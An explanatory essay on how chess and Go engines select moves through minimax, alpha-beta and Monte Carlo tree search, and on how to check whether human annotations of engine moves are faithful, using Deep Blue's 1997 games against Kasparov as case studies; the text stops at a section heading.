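# Human explanations of game-engine moves and how to test whether they are faithful

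## How an engine chooses a move and what an explanation can be about

A game engine is a computer program that takes a position in a game such as chess or Go and returns a move, usually with a score and the best continuation it found for both sides. Engines now play better than the strongest humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, chess programs kept improving for the next two decades, and Go engines built on neural networks became superhuman in the 2010s. Professionals now prepare their openings with an engine, and commentators check their opinions against one during live games. An engine's output doesn't include the reason for a move, so anyone who wants to know it has to look elsewhere.

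People mostly get explanations of an engine's moves from an annotator, a person or program that explains in words a move another player chose. Coaches and magazine columnists do this, and lately language models do too. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) describes the search trees and scores that engines produce as accurate but cumbersome to interpret, even for skilled players. An annotator might instead write that White gives up a pawn to open lines against the king, or that a Go stone builds influence towards the centre. Such a sentence can be correct about the game but wrong about why the program chose the move. Checking this requires knowing what happens inside the program between receiving the position and choosing the move.

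### Minimax and the evaluation function

The classical method builds a tree of possible moves. From the current position, the program generates every legal move, then every reply, and so on to some depth, measured in plies. A ply is one move by one player. Most branches do not reach checkmate or a draw within the depth the program can search, and the positions where it stops are called leaves. The engine's evaluation function then scores each leaf without searching further. Chess engines calculate scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and usually display them in pawns. A score of +0.60 means that White is better by 60 centipawns, and −0.30 means that Black is better by 30.

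The minimax rule carries these numbers back up to the current position. When it is Black's turn, a position gets the lowest score among Black's moves, since Black will pick the move that is worst for White, and when it is White's turn, it gets the highest score among White's moves. Working up from the leaves, the program ends with a score for each of its possible moves that assumes both sides play the best moves, as judged by the leaf scores.

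Two plies are enough to see this at work. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Minimax score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.77 |
| B | +1.4 | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.73 |

Black's best answer to either move is the second reply, which leaves White at +0.6 after A and −0.3 after B, so the engine plays A. The +1.4 under B doesn't affect the choice, because Black will not allow it. Move A followed by the second reply is the main line, the sequence of best moves for both sides that the engine reports. Minimax doesn't use the averages in the last column, which matter only for a different kind of search described below.

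What goes into a leaf's number depends on the engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the open-source chess engine Stockfish as it stood when it won a major engine championship in 2016. Its evaluation function worked from a long list of handcrafted features: material, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety, possession of both bishops, outposts (advanced squares where a piece is hard to dislodge), and tables that give each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. The developers gave each feature φ a weight w, which they tuned partly by hand and partly automatically, and the score of a position s was the weighted sum:

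v(s) = φ₁(s)·w₁ + φ₂(s)·w₂ + φ₃(s)·w₃ + …

Made-up numbers can show how the leaf behind A's +0.6 gets its score. Material is level. White gets +0.30 for the two bishops, +0.25 for a knight on an outpost and +0.20 for mobility, and loses 0.15 for a slightly exposed king, for a total of +0.60. An annotator who wrote that White's active pieces make up for the loose king would be describing fairly accurately the terms that gave A its score. But those terms describe the leaf, not the current position, where White may not have an outpost yet. In a serious search, the leaf can be dozens of plies away, in a position that never occurs in the game.

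A sum like this is also accurate only in quiet positions. If the search stopped just after White's queen had taken a defended pawn, the sum would include the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen to the recapture. Stockfish therefore ran a further, narrower search at each leaf, called a quiescence search, to resolve pending captures and checks before applying the evaluation function. As a result, the position that produced the score could be somewhat deeper than the engine's reported depth.

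Later versions of Stockfish score positions with a neural network, so people can no longer see how much king safety or outposts count by reading a list of weights. The tree search still works on the same principle as in earlier versions.

### Alpha-beta search

Plain minimax spends most of its time on lines that cannot affect its choice of move. Alpha-beta search returns the same move but skips continuations that can no longer change the choice. It keeps two running numbers. Alpha is the score White is already guaranteed, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

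The search starts with move A. It scores all three replies, gives A a value of +0.6 and sets alpha to +0.6. It then moves on to B. The first reply scores +1.4, but Black may have a better one. The second scores −0.3, which leaves White worse off than A would, so the search abandons B without scoring the third reply. That reply is worth +1.1, but the search would still have chosen A if it were worth −9.

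Chess players will recognize the reasoning. Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha-Beta* gives an example in which White has already found a move that keeps the game even, and Black's first reply to the next candidate wins a rook. Another reply might win the queen, but the search doesn't need to check, because one refutation is enough to reject the candidate. From three plies onward, the search can also use beta to drop lines that are too good for White, because Black would have avoided them earlier in the tree.

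When the search ends, it has an exact score for A but only an upper bound of −0.3 for B. B happens to be worth exactly −0.3 here, but the search has not established that. Some implementations keep even less information. In the fail-hard version of the algorithm, the function never returns a number outside the window between alpha and beta, so it returns +0.6 for B, the same as for A, and the program prefers A only because B's score did not exceed A's. The fail-soft version returns −0.3 for B. Both versions play A. Someone who took the returned numbers as exact scores would conclude from the fail-hard version that the moves are equally good and from the fail-soft version that B is worse by exactly 0.9 pawns, but the search established neither conclusion.

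The order in which the program tries moves greatly affects how much work it does. If it starts with B, it must examine all three replies to B to find that B scores −0.3, and then all three replies to A, because none of them scores −0.3 or lower. That makes six leaves, compared with five when it started with A. If it starts with A and tries the refutation of B before the other replies to B, it examines only four.

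On a real board the savings are enormous. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the full tree has b^d leaves. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round half of d up and then down. Chess offers about 35 moves a turn. At six plies the full tree has 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 leaves, about 1.84 billion, while the best case for alpha-beta is 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749. That is roughly one leaf in 21,000. The exponent halves because, for every move that White rejects, the search needs one good reply from Black and not all 35.

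Perfect ordering would require knowing the best move beforehand, but good programs come close. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. Away from the leaves, at positions where the search cut off a branch, the first move tried caused the cutoff more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Close to the leaves, the figure dropped to about 90 per cent for chess and checkers and 75 per cent for Othello. These are old programs, and the exact percentages matter less here than the implication that an engine usually rejects a move because of the first reply it tries.

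Plaat and colleagues also describe a case in which two replies each refute the same move. One starts a series of checks that wins a queen, and the other starts a quiet sequence that ends in a small positional advantage. If the program tries the quiet reply first, it gets a cutoff and never examines the checks. An annotator looking at the same position will very likely write that the move loses the queen, which is true but is not why the engine rejected it.

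Alpha-beta removes only branches that provably cannot affect the result, but the Stockfish of 2016 also used rules of thumb. Null-move pruning, for instance, assumes that passing the turn would be worse than any real move, which lets the engine discard branches with little computation. Other rules made the engine search unpromising moves less deeply. It could therefore reject a good move even though its search tree contained no refutation of that move. The engine also stored scores in a table so that it did not have to search a position again after reaching it by a different move order. It could also take moves from an opening book or from an endgame database whose results had been calculated exhaustively in advance.

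### One leaf supplies the score

In alpha-beta search, A's score of +0.6 is the value of a single leaf, which the search carries up unchanged. The leaves at +0.9 and +0.8 are not averaged into it. They rule out better replies for Black, just as the leaves under B rule out a better move for White. In the best case at six plies, one leaf supplies the score and the other 85,748 rule out alternatives. Popular accounts often describe an engine as weighing up millions of positions and choosing the move that does best overall, which is wrong for alpha-beta search.

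A more accurate explanation of the choice would therefore be that if Black defends as well as the search could manage, A leads to one particular position worth +0.6 to White, and that the search found a reply to B that holds White to less. "A leads to good positions" and "A works in most lines" do not describe the choice, because it depends on a single position and a refutation.

Because the choice depends on one leaf, it is also vulnerable to errors in the evaluation function. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax propagates the biggest errors to the root of the tree. A position that the function badly overrates is likely to be selected when the search takes the highest score. When that happens, the engine chooses the move because of a scoring error further down the tree. An annotator can still find a convincing strategic justification for the move, and may even be right that the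 move is good.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of the positions it reaches. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, grows its tree one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows a sequence of moves and replies until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. A neural network then gives that position a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how promising the move is. The program adds the position to the tree and includes v in the running average for each move along the path, reversing its sign for every other move because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

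The rule that selects which move to visit next favours moves with a high average so far, a high probability from the network and few visits. AlphaZero inherited its formula from an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero. At each position the search picks the move a for which this sum is largest:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the visits that went through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, n(a) is the number of those visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

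Suppose move X has had six visits with an average of 0.20, and move Y has had four with an average of 0.15. The network gives each a probability of 0.5, and c is 1. X then scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 3.16 / 7, or about 0.43, and Y scores 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.16 / 5, or about 0.47. Y gets the next visit despite its lower average because it has had fewer visits. If that visit returns −0.25, Y's average falls to 0.07 and its score to about 0.35. X now scores about 0.44, so it gets the next visit.

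When its search ends, AlphaZero in match play chooses the move with the most visits, which need not be the move with the highest average. In its training games, where it made 800 visits before each move, it drew a move at random in proportion to the visits. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general rule: the probability of a move is proportional to its share of the visits raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature. If one move has 600 of 800 visits and another has 200, the program plays them 75 and 25 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 90 and 10 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of playing the more visited move approaches 100 per cent. If the program plays the less visited move in a training game, chance is part of the reason, and no strategic explanation will include it.

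The two-move tree shows how averaging and minimax relate. If all of Black's replies received equal numbers of visits, A would average +0.77 and B +0.73, almost a tie. But the same selection rule applies at Black's turns, from Black's side, so it steers visits towards the replies that hurt White. If the replies to B have had 10, 80 and 10 visits, B averages +0.01. If the replies to A have had 25, 50 and 25, A averages about +0.73. As visits accumulate, both averages drift towards the minimax scores, and here both methods choose A. The average still includes every leaf the search visited, so an annotator who says that the move "works in most lines" is at least describing the right kind of quantity.

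Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging for a program with a neural network. The network's scores contain spurious errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, whereas minimax would pick out the worst of them. The network also guides the search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It needed so few because the network's move probabilities concentrated its visits. Such selectivity matters even more in Go, which allows about 250 moves a turn. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would need more than 31 million leaves to search six plies deep. The network's first guess is therefore among the causes of the engine's move. If the network gave a move a tiny probability, the search may have hardly visited it, and the engine's failure to choose it then reflects that guess much more than any refutation.

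### Why strategic language can still be right

Strategic terms can describe part of an engine's calculation. In the Stockfish of 2016, king safety and pawn structure were terms in the sum that scored a position. An annotator who used those words about the right leaf position was naming quantities the engine had computed.

With a learned evaluation function the question is harder, but strategic knowledge may well be in there. AlphaZero's network receives the placement of the pieces over the last eight positions and a few facts that the rules require, such as castling rights and repetitions. Nobody tells it about weak kings or good outposts. Training adjusts its internal weights θ to make the following quantity as small as possible over a great many games of self-play:

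(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards the result z of the game. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the search's visit distribution. The last term keeps the weights small. The formula has no term for strategy, but a network that has to predict results from a board without searching will do better if it responds to features that correlate with the result, such as an exposed king in many positions.

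AlphaZero's openings are indirect evidence that human strategic explanations may apply to engine moves. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve most common human chess openings and found that AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from, came to play each of them frequently during training. This overlap in moves falls well short of showing that AlphaZero and humans share reasons, and researchers have to measure whether a given network contains a given concept. Still, the overlap makes it reasonable to consider strategic explanations. "White gets the safer king" can be a true account of a move chosen by search, because the difference in king safety may be what raised the score of the deciding leaf.

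### Three questions that an annotation can answer

Suppose that move B in the two-move tree captures a pawn, and that Black's second reply brings a knight to the centre. An annotator writes, "White declines the pawn, since taking it would let the black knight settle in the centre." This sentence can be read as answering any of three questions.

An explanation may be about why the move is good, which makes it a claim about chess. It might say, for example, that a knight can reach the centre, that White can't chase it away, and that White suffers if it stays. A strong player can check these claims at a board, with any engine or none, and the results would be the same if a beginner had played the move by accident.

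An explanation may instead be about why the engine chose the move, which makes it a claim about one program on one run. For an alpha-beta engine, the relevant facts are the leaf that gave A its score, the reply that refuted B, and whatever went into the evaluation of those positions. For Monte Carlo tree search, they are the visits, the averages and the network's probabilities. If B's score of −0.3 is made up of +1.00 for the extra pawn, −0.60 for the black knight's outpost, −0.40 for mobility and −0.30 for king safety, the annotator has named the largest item that counted against B. If the same score is made up of +1.00 for the pawn and −1.30 for a white rook that the capture leaves trapped, the annotator has missed the cause, even though the engine plays the same move and the knight still lands in the centre.

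Finally, the sentence may be about what a player should learn from the move, which depends largely on the player. "Don't grab pawns while your pieces are asleep" is false in many positions and corresponds to nothing in most engines, but following it can still win a club player several extra games a year. A complete record of the search explains in full detail why the engine chose the move, but teaches almost nobody anything. Cui and colleagues describe the same dilemma for people who build explanation systems. Search trees are too cumbersome to read, while concepts such as "king safety" are easy to read but don't specify which moves to make. Cui and colleagues aim to make players stronger. By their account, earlier researchers working on automatic commentary mainly tried to justify why a move makes sense.

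*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly treats three qualities of an explanation of a language model as separate things to evaluate: whether people find it coherent and understandable, whether it reflects the model's underlying computation, and whether it helps users do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be readable and persuasive but not reflect the computation.

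### Plausible, faithful and confabulated

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a competent reader, whatever produced the move. In practice, it gives a reason why the move is good that such a reader would accept. A plausible explanation can still be wrong. Most players would find the sentence about the knight plausible even if White can drive the knight off with a pawn, which they would have to check on the board.

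A faithful explanation names what actually led the engine to choose the move. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) draw nearly the same distinction for language models in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. They call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. An explanation can have either property without the other. When the trapped rook accounts for B's score, the sentence about the knight is plausible but unfaithful. "The search tried the second reply, got a value below alpha and stopped" is faithful as far as it goes, but it doesn't resemble human reasoning about chess.

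Confabulation is a sincere explanation that does not match the real cause of the choice. It differs from a lie because the annotator believes it. With engine moves, it typically happens when an annotator studies the position, works out why the move is good, and then presents that as the engine's reason without having examined the program, as in "the engine saw that the knight would be too strong". If the trapped rook was the cause, "taking the pawn would let the knight settle" is still a fair comment on the position, but "the engine declined the pawn because of the knight" is a confabulation. Annotators tend to use the two forms interchangeably.

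Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees. A Monte Carlo search may draw on thousands of leaves, so an annotator can't reasonably be faulted for leaving nearly all of them out. But whatever the explanation does name should have made a difference to the choice, preferably a large one. Writers also use the word "faithful" in different ways. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy well enough for a player to pick the intended moves. A description could pass that test by listing the right moves with no reasons or with wrong reasons.

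Agarwal and colleagues observe that faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there are no ground-truth explanations to compare against. Engines are easier to check than most systems, because a programmer can record an alpha-beta search, find the leaf position that produced the score, and list the replies that refuted the alternatives. If the evaluation function is handcrafted, the programmer can also print the terms that add up to the score. If it is learned, the record ends with the leaf's score and the network that produced it, and the strategic part of an explanation is usually a claim about why the network gave that score.

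Even the best human players may struggle to catch a bad explanation of an engine's move. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, discussed engines in an interview at the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. In the excerpts that the free chess server Lichess published, he is fairly positive about engines as teachers. He says a player who simply follows an engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" there, though still short of the details and finesses. Cui and colleagues quote a more pessimistic remark from the same interview, that humans have lost the ability to argue with engines. They can still disagree, Anand said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". He was talking about the players' own reasons, not the engine's, but a grandmaster who distrusts a move but cannot say what is wrong with it is poorly placed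 to dispute an explanation of it. Many annotators are weaker players than Anand, and they will tend to accept the move first and look for reasons afterwards.

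## Establish what produced the move

Explaining why an engine played a move requires a record of the run that produced it. A later run, with a newer version or on a faster computer, may choose a different move or reach the same move through a different search. The record rarely explains the move on its own, but it takes only minutes to make and immediately rules out many explanations.

### What to record

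| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Program, exact version and neural network file | Two versions with the same name can score a position differently |
| Settings, including threads, memory for stored scores, opening book, endgame tables and any limit on playing strength | Each of these can change the move |
| Hardware, time limit and time used | They determine where the search stopped |
| Depth reached and number of positions searched | Depth alone means different things in different programs |
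| The full log, with every change of preferred move | It shows whether the choice was settled early or at the last moment |
| Scores of several candidate moves | They show how close the alternatives were |
| The move that reached the board | It may not be the move the search chose |

Engine settings are easy to overlook. Stockfish has a skill setting for people who want a weaker opponent. When it is set below the maximum, the program adds some randomness and sometimes plays a move that its search ranked below the best one. An annotator who doesn't know about the setting will look for hidden merits in a move that the engine scored as inferior.

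Scoring the other candidate moves usually requires a separate run, because alpha-beta search leaves only bounds for them. Most engines have an option to score the best three or four moves properly. This is slower, so in the same time the engine reaches a lower depth and may even prefer a different move. It is best to keep the original log and let the second run reach at least the same depth.

A log from Deep Blue's six-game match against world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997 shows how much such a record can settle. In the second game, Deep Blue had White, and at move 37 it could either move its queen to b6 to go after Black's pawns (written 37.Qb6) or move its bishop to e4, in the centre (37.Be4). It played the bishop move, which astonished Kasparov. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) quotes what he wrote a week after the match, that the machine had shown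 "a very human sense of danger". The grandmaster John Nunn explained that the bishop took away Black's only chance of counterplay, in notes reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014).

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, posted the machine's log for this move in a forum thread, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* It contains four entries:

| Depth | T | Preferred move | Score |
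|---|---|---|---|
| 9(6) | 9 | Qb6 | 53 |
| 10(6) | 33 | Qb6 | 55 |
| 11(6) | 182 | Be4 | 37, after Qb6 had dropped to 32 |
| 12(6), stopped by the clock | 199 | Be4 | 37 |

The scores appear to be in centipawns and the times in seconds. Hyatt reads a depth of 9(6) as nine plies in the main software plus six on the special chess chips, or fifteen before extensions. He warns against comparing these depths with those of current engines, which report larger numbers but skip far more lines of play.

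Deep Blue ranked the queen move first until it searched one ply deeper and the move's score fell by 23 centipawns. That drop is the only thing in the log that corresponds to the sense of danger. The bishop move then led by 5 centipawns. If the search had stopped at T = 33, Deep Blue would have played the queen move. Hyatt ran Crafty on the same position and got much the same pattern. The queen move scored +1.13 at depth 22 but fell to +0.51 at depth 23, where the bishop move scored +0.70. He concluded that a program's choice between the two moves depends more on the time limit than on anything else.

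This evidence makes it hard to say that Deep Blue was bound to play the bishop move, though it doesn't refute Nunn, whose note is about chess. The log also lets us check simpler facts. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the machine spent roughly fifteen minutes on the move, but the log stops at 199 seconds. They may have had move 36 in mind, when the queen could also have gone to b6.

### Why a second run can choose differently

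Even with the same version, settings and time limit, a modern engine may play different moves in the same position on different runs. It divides its search among several threads, which run at the same time on different processor cores. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006) that processors waste a huge amount of time unless they start from shared bounds on what the position is worth. Chess engines now do much of this sharing through the table of stored scores.

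Suppose one thread is about to store a deep score for some position, and a second thread reaches the same position by a different move order. If the second thread arrives just after the score is stored, it reuses that score, but if it arrives just before, it searches the position less deeply and gets a slightly different number. That number may change which branch it cuts off or which move it tries first, and the difference spreads through the tree. Which thread gets there first depends on how the operating system schedules them, and engine logs don't record that.

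Deep Blue had the same property. In *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, a report from the first match between the two, Popyack (1996) writes that Hsu, the machine's principal designer, told him that when two moves had equal scores, Deep Blue played the one it found first. Its 256 chess processors worked in parallel and did not always return their results in the same order, so a tie could go the other way the next time, and the moves that had beaten the machine once might not beat it again.

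An ordinary alpha-beta engine with one thread, an empty transposition table and a fixed number of positions to search will repeat its search exactly. If the limit is in seconds instead, the search can vary even with one thread, because a computer doesn't get through the same number of positions every second.

To find out whether a choice is stable, an annotator can clear the table and repeat the run. If the engine plays a different move with probability p each time, the chance that n runs all miss it is

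(1 − p)ⁿ

If the engine plays a different move 20 per cent of the time, ten runs will miss that move about 11 per cent of the time and twenty runs about 1 per cent. Twenty identical results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an alternative that the engine plays more than about 14 per cent of the time, but they don't prove that it always plays the same move.

Suppose the engine plays A in thirteen runs out of twenty and B in the other seven, and an annotator writes that White had to play A because the bishop needed the long diagonal. The position was the same in every run, so the bishop needed the diagonal just as much when the engine played B. The diagonal may well have raised A's score enough to put it level with B, but the timing of the threads decided which of the two the engine played on any single run. An accurate annotator would write that the engine scored A and B about equally,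 and might add that the diagonal was a point in A's favour.

Playing the same move every time doesn't show that the move was necessary, either. A single-threaded engine searching a fixed number of positions will always choose A over B, even if A leads by one centipawn, because it repeats the same calculation. Repetition tests how sensitive the choice is to timing. To claim that a move was necessary, the annotator needs scores showing that the other candidates were clearly worse. Campbell told Spicer of many cases in which Deep Blue played a move that upset his team and they assumed a bug, but a long investigation showed that any other move would have lost or left the machine significantly worse off.

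### Moves that do not come from a full search

Some moves come from an opening book, a stored list of moves for the start of the game. Deep Blue's book drew on a century of grandmaster games, and its programmers could add to it by hand. In the last game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn on move 8, and Kasparov resigned eleven moves later. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes a later interview in which he said he had not expected a machine to give up a piece without something concrete in return. When Deep Blue took the pawn at once, he concluded that somebody had put the move in beforehand. If he was right, people had judged the attack to be worth a knight before the game, and it would be false to say that Deep Blue had made that judgement. An instant reply with no search in the log is usually enough to identify a book move.

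An opening book can also include a program's own past games. According to Popyack, Deep Blue's games against Kasparov went into its database, and at some point the program would stop repeating moves from a game it had lost. It could avoid a move because of an earlier loss, regardless of how its search would have evaluated the position.

Time limits can also affect which move a program plays. In an interview, Campbell describes how Deep Blue gave each move a certain amount of time, extended it if things were going wrong, and stopped at a final cut-off whatever the state of the search. The last two minutes might add only one ply. For 37.Be4 that extra ply mattered, and the log shows that the search stopped partway through the next one. When a search stops partway through a ply, the program may play a move before examining the alternatives at that depth.

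Faults in the program can be hard to notice. Campbell found that chess programs with "the most horrendous errors" still played reasonable moves, because the search kept them from losing material and the rest of the evaluation still worked. A sensible move is therefore weak evidence that everything worked. To find faults, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against Deep Blue every day and reported anything suspicious, including moves that appeared only for an instant in its predicted line of play. The team traced each report to the search or the evaluation function, and sometimes to a mistake by Benjamin.

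### When the full basis is known and there is no story

With few enough pieces on the board, a program can look the move up in an endgame tablebase, which lists every possible position with those pieces and its result under best play. Programmers build it backwards. They give every checkmate a distance D of 0 and then, one ply at a time, fill in the positions that lead there:

- if the player to move can win, D = 1 + the smallest D among the moves that leave the opponent lost
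- if the player to move is lost, D = 1 + the largest D among all the moves

Suppose the tablebase entry for a position is a win in 401 plies. Three moves keep the win and leave the opponent lost in 400, 404 and 412 plies. The program plays the one that leads to 400. It uses no evaluation function, and the fact that this move wins fastest fully explains the choice.

Deep Blue had such tables for all positions with five or fewer pieces and for some with six. Some positions take hundreds of moves to win, as Campbell mentioned to Spicer. Endgame specialists who played through the longest wins found them incomprehensible. For long stretches the pieces move without any progress a person could point to, and the reason one square is right and another wrong may become clear only a hundred moves later.

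Contrary to a common assumption, an engine's move can seem mysterious even when people have all the information about the program, as they do here. Anyone can verify each step by hand, but an annotator still has nothing to tell a player beyond "400 is less than 404". A strategic story covers many positions with one idea, such as driving the king to the edge, but there may be no short idea that covers the positions in a long tablebase win. If someone found one, it would be a discovery about chess but not the reason the program played the move.

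Even the explanation "the program chose the fastest win" can be wrong, because some tablebases store the number of moves to checkmate, while others store the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move. A program using the second kind may give away a piece for no apparent reason, because that brings the next capture closer and the position is still won. Engines also consult tablebases during an ordinary search, so the score of the current position may come from an entry for a position twenty moves later. The record should include which tablebases the engine had and whether it used them.

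### Deep Blue's 44...Rd1

The best-known case of a story about a faulty move comes from the first game of the 1997 match, on 3 May. Kasparov had White and was winning. After his 44th move the pieces stood as follows:

- White: king f2, rook g4, bishop c3, pawns a3, b4, c2, f6 and g6
- Black: king h6, rooks d5 and e8, pawns a4, b5, c6 and e4

White's pawns on f6 and g6 stood side by side, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook from d5 to d1, at the far end of the board (44...Rd1). The move didn't give check or do anything to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

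The natural alternative was a check, 44...Rf5+. In Nunn's analysis, which Friedel reprinted, White's best reply is to bring the king to e3. White then loses the bishop but makes a new queen on move 53, and Black is still giving checks on move 58. So the check would probably have lost too, but much more slowly.

Kasparov's team had to make sense of this without a log. Campbell told Foo in 2014, for the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that he had heard the team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. By the usual account, they concluded that Deep Blue had searched far enough ahead to find that the check was hopeless. The check does seem to lose, but this account is wrong about what caused the move.

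Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, interviewed Campbell for his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). According to the extract in Coldewey's report for NBC News, *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, Campbell told Silver that a bug had caused the move and that Kasparov had never considered this possibility. Campbell told Foo that Deep Blue was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and "at the last second" it switched to a completely different one. He called the move random.

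Feng-hsiung Hsu had told nearly the same story ten years earlier in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), and another contributor to Hyatt's thread quotes the relevant passages. Deep Blue's intended move was 44...Rf5, but a bug related to how the program handled time control made it play 44...Rd1. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Hsu's colleague Joseph Hoane fixed it that night, so the program that played game 2 was not the one that had played 44...Rd1, and rerunning the position on it would have shown nothing about the fault.

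Later retellings changed the mechanism. In Finley (2012), an article for *Wired*, the machine was unable to select a move and picked one at random. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, says that the move was "allegedly" a fail-safe for when Deep Blue could not find a desirable one. In both versions, the search failed to find a suitable move and the program followed a designed fallback. Hsu's account and what Campbell told Foo are different: the search found a move, but the program failed to play it. The two designers' accounts deserve more weight because they knew the code and agree about the intended move. Neither explains exactly how the bug produced that particular rook move, so "arbitrary" is a safer word than "random".

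The log could show which of these versions is correct. In the entry for 37.Be4 in game 2, the search's final choice matches the move played. If Hsu is right, the entry for move 44 of game 1 should show the search ending on 44...Rf5 and the program playing 44...Rd1. If the search ended without choosing a move, the entry should show no final choice, and if Kasparov's team was right, it should show the search ending on 44...Rd1. The quoted passages from Hsu don't reproduce the entry. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (The Conversation, 2017) recounts that IBM released the detailed logs only after it had retired the machine. Nobody on Kasparov's side could therefore have checked the entry at the time.

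Their guess was not foolish. Campbell told Spicer that once his team had debugged its programs, a strange move was almost always a good move that they had failed to understand. Hyatt, who knew computer chess far better than Kasparov's team did, made a similar guess many years later. He first called the idea of a random move "nonsense" and, by another contributor's account, suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could see. He changed his mind when shown the passages from Hsu's book, which he had proofread and forgotten.

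Press reports have also confused this move with others. Finley places it at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, "depending on who's telling the story", and illustrates it with a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about a refined defensive move made "while ahead". Deep Blue was losing in game 1, so Seirawan must have meant a move from game 2, very likely 37.Be4. "Deep Blue's 44th move" could also refer to 44.Kf1 in game 2, which put the king on the wrong square and gave Kasparov a forced draw, but he missed it and resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute that mistake to a drawing line that ran a few plies beyond the machine's search, a cause unrelated to the bug.

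The claim that 44...Rd1 damaged Kasparov's later play is Nate Silver's inference. He wrote that Kasparov had taken the move for "a sign of superior intelligence". Boyd (2015), in a radio essay, and Kasparov's website both attribute that sentence to Silver, but Finley attributes it to Campbell. Campbell's own theory is that Kasparov resigned game 2 because he overestimated the machine, but he told Foo that he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard relayed to Foo a flat denial that the move had any effect.

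People can misjudge what affected them, so the denial doesn't settle the matter. But the reports from 1997 also suggest that the bug wasn't what affected Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat don't mention 44...Rd1 in their account of game 1. They describe an exuberant Kasparov answering questions from the audience afterwards, and write that Deep Blue's play had matched his expectations. A week after the match, he said that the second game had left a scar in his memory.

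## Split the explanation into claims and check each on the board

Nunn's note about Black's counterplay after Deep Blue's 37.Be4 was a claim about chess, while Kasparov's remark about a sense of danger was a claim about the machine. Annotators often put both kinds of claim in one sentence, so a checker has to separate them before testing them.

### Four kinds of claim

The sentence from the two-move tree, "White declines the pawn, since taking it would let the black knight settle in the centre", contains at least four claims.

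| Kind of claim | In this sentence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Board fact | White can take a pawn | Look at the position and the rules |
| What follows | After the capture, Black's knight reaches the centre and White cannot drive it off | Play out the moves, including White's best tries |
| Judgement of the move | Taking the pawn is worse than declining it | Compare engine scores for both moves |
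| The engine's reason | The engine declined because of the knight | Use the record of the run and experiments on the engine |

In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) sorted human comments in a similar way. They collected about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from a forum where players annotate their own games. About 31 per cent of the sentences described the move, and another 31 per cent gave a plan or a reason. Only 8 per cent judged the quality of the move, and 4 per cent compared it with other moves. The rest covered the general course of the game, advice or chat. These shares are rough because they come from a simple classifier that was only 65 per cent accurate on plans and reasons. Even the hand-sorted examples are debatable. In the paper's appendix, "maybe Ke1 was better" counts as a reason, though it looks more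 like a comparison.

Many of these forum players were explaining their own moves, so a player who writes "I wish to defend the pawn" is reporting their own intention. Someone annotating an engine's move has no such access. Researchers on automatic commentary have often avoided sentences about plans and reasons. Jhamtani and colleagues left them out when training programs to write comments, because they varied too much to learn. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, also kept to descriptions, judgements and comparisons, and warned that their program would probably get other kinds of comment wrong.

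### How to split a comment

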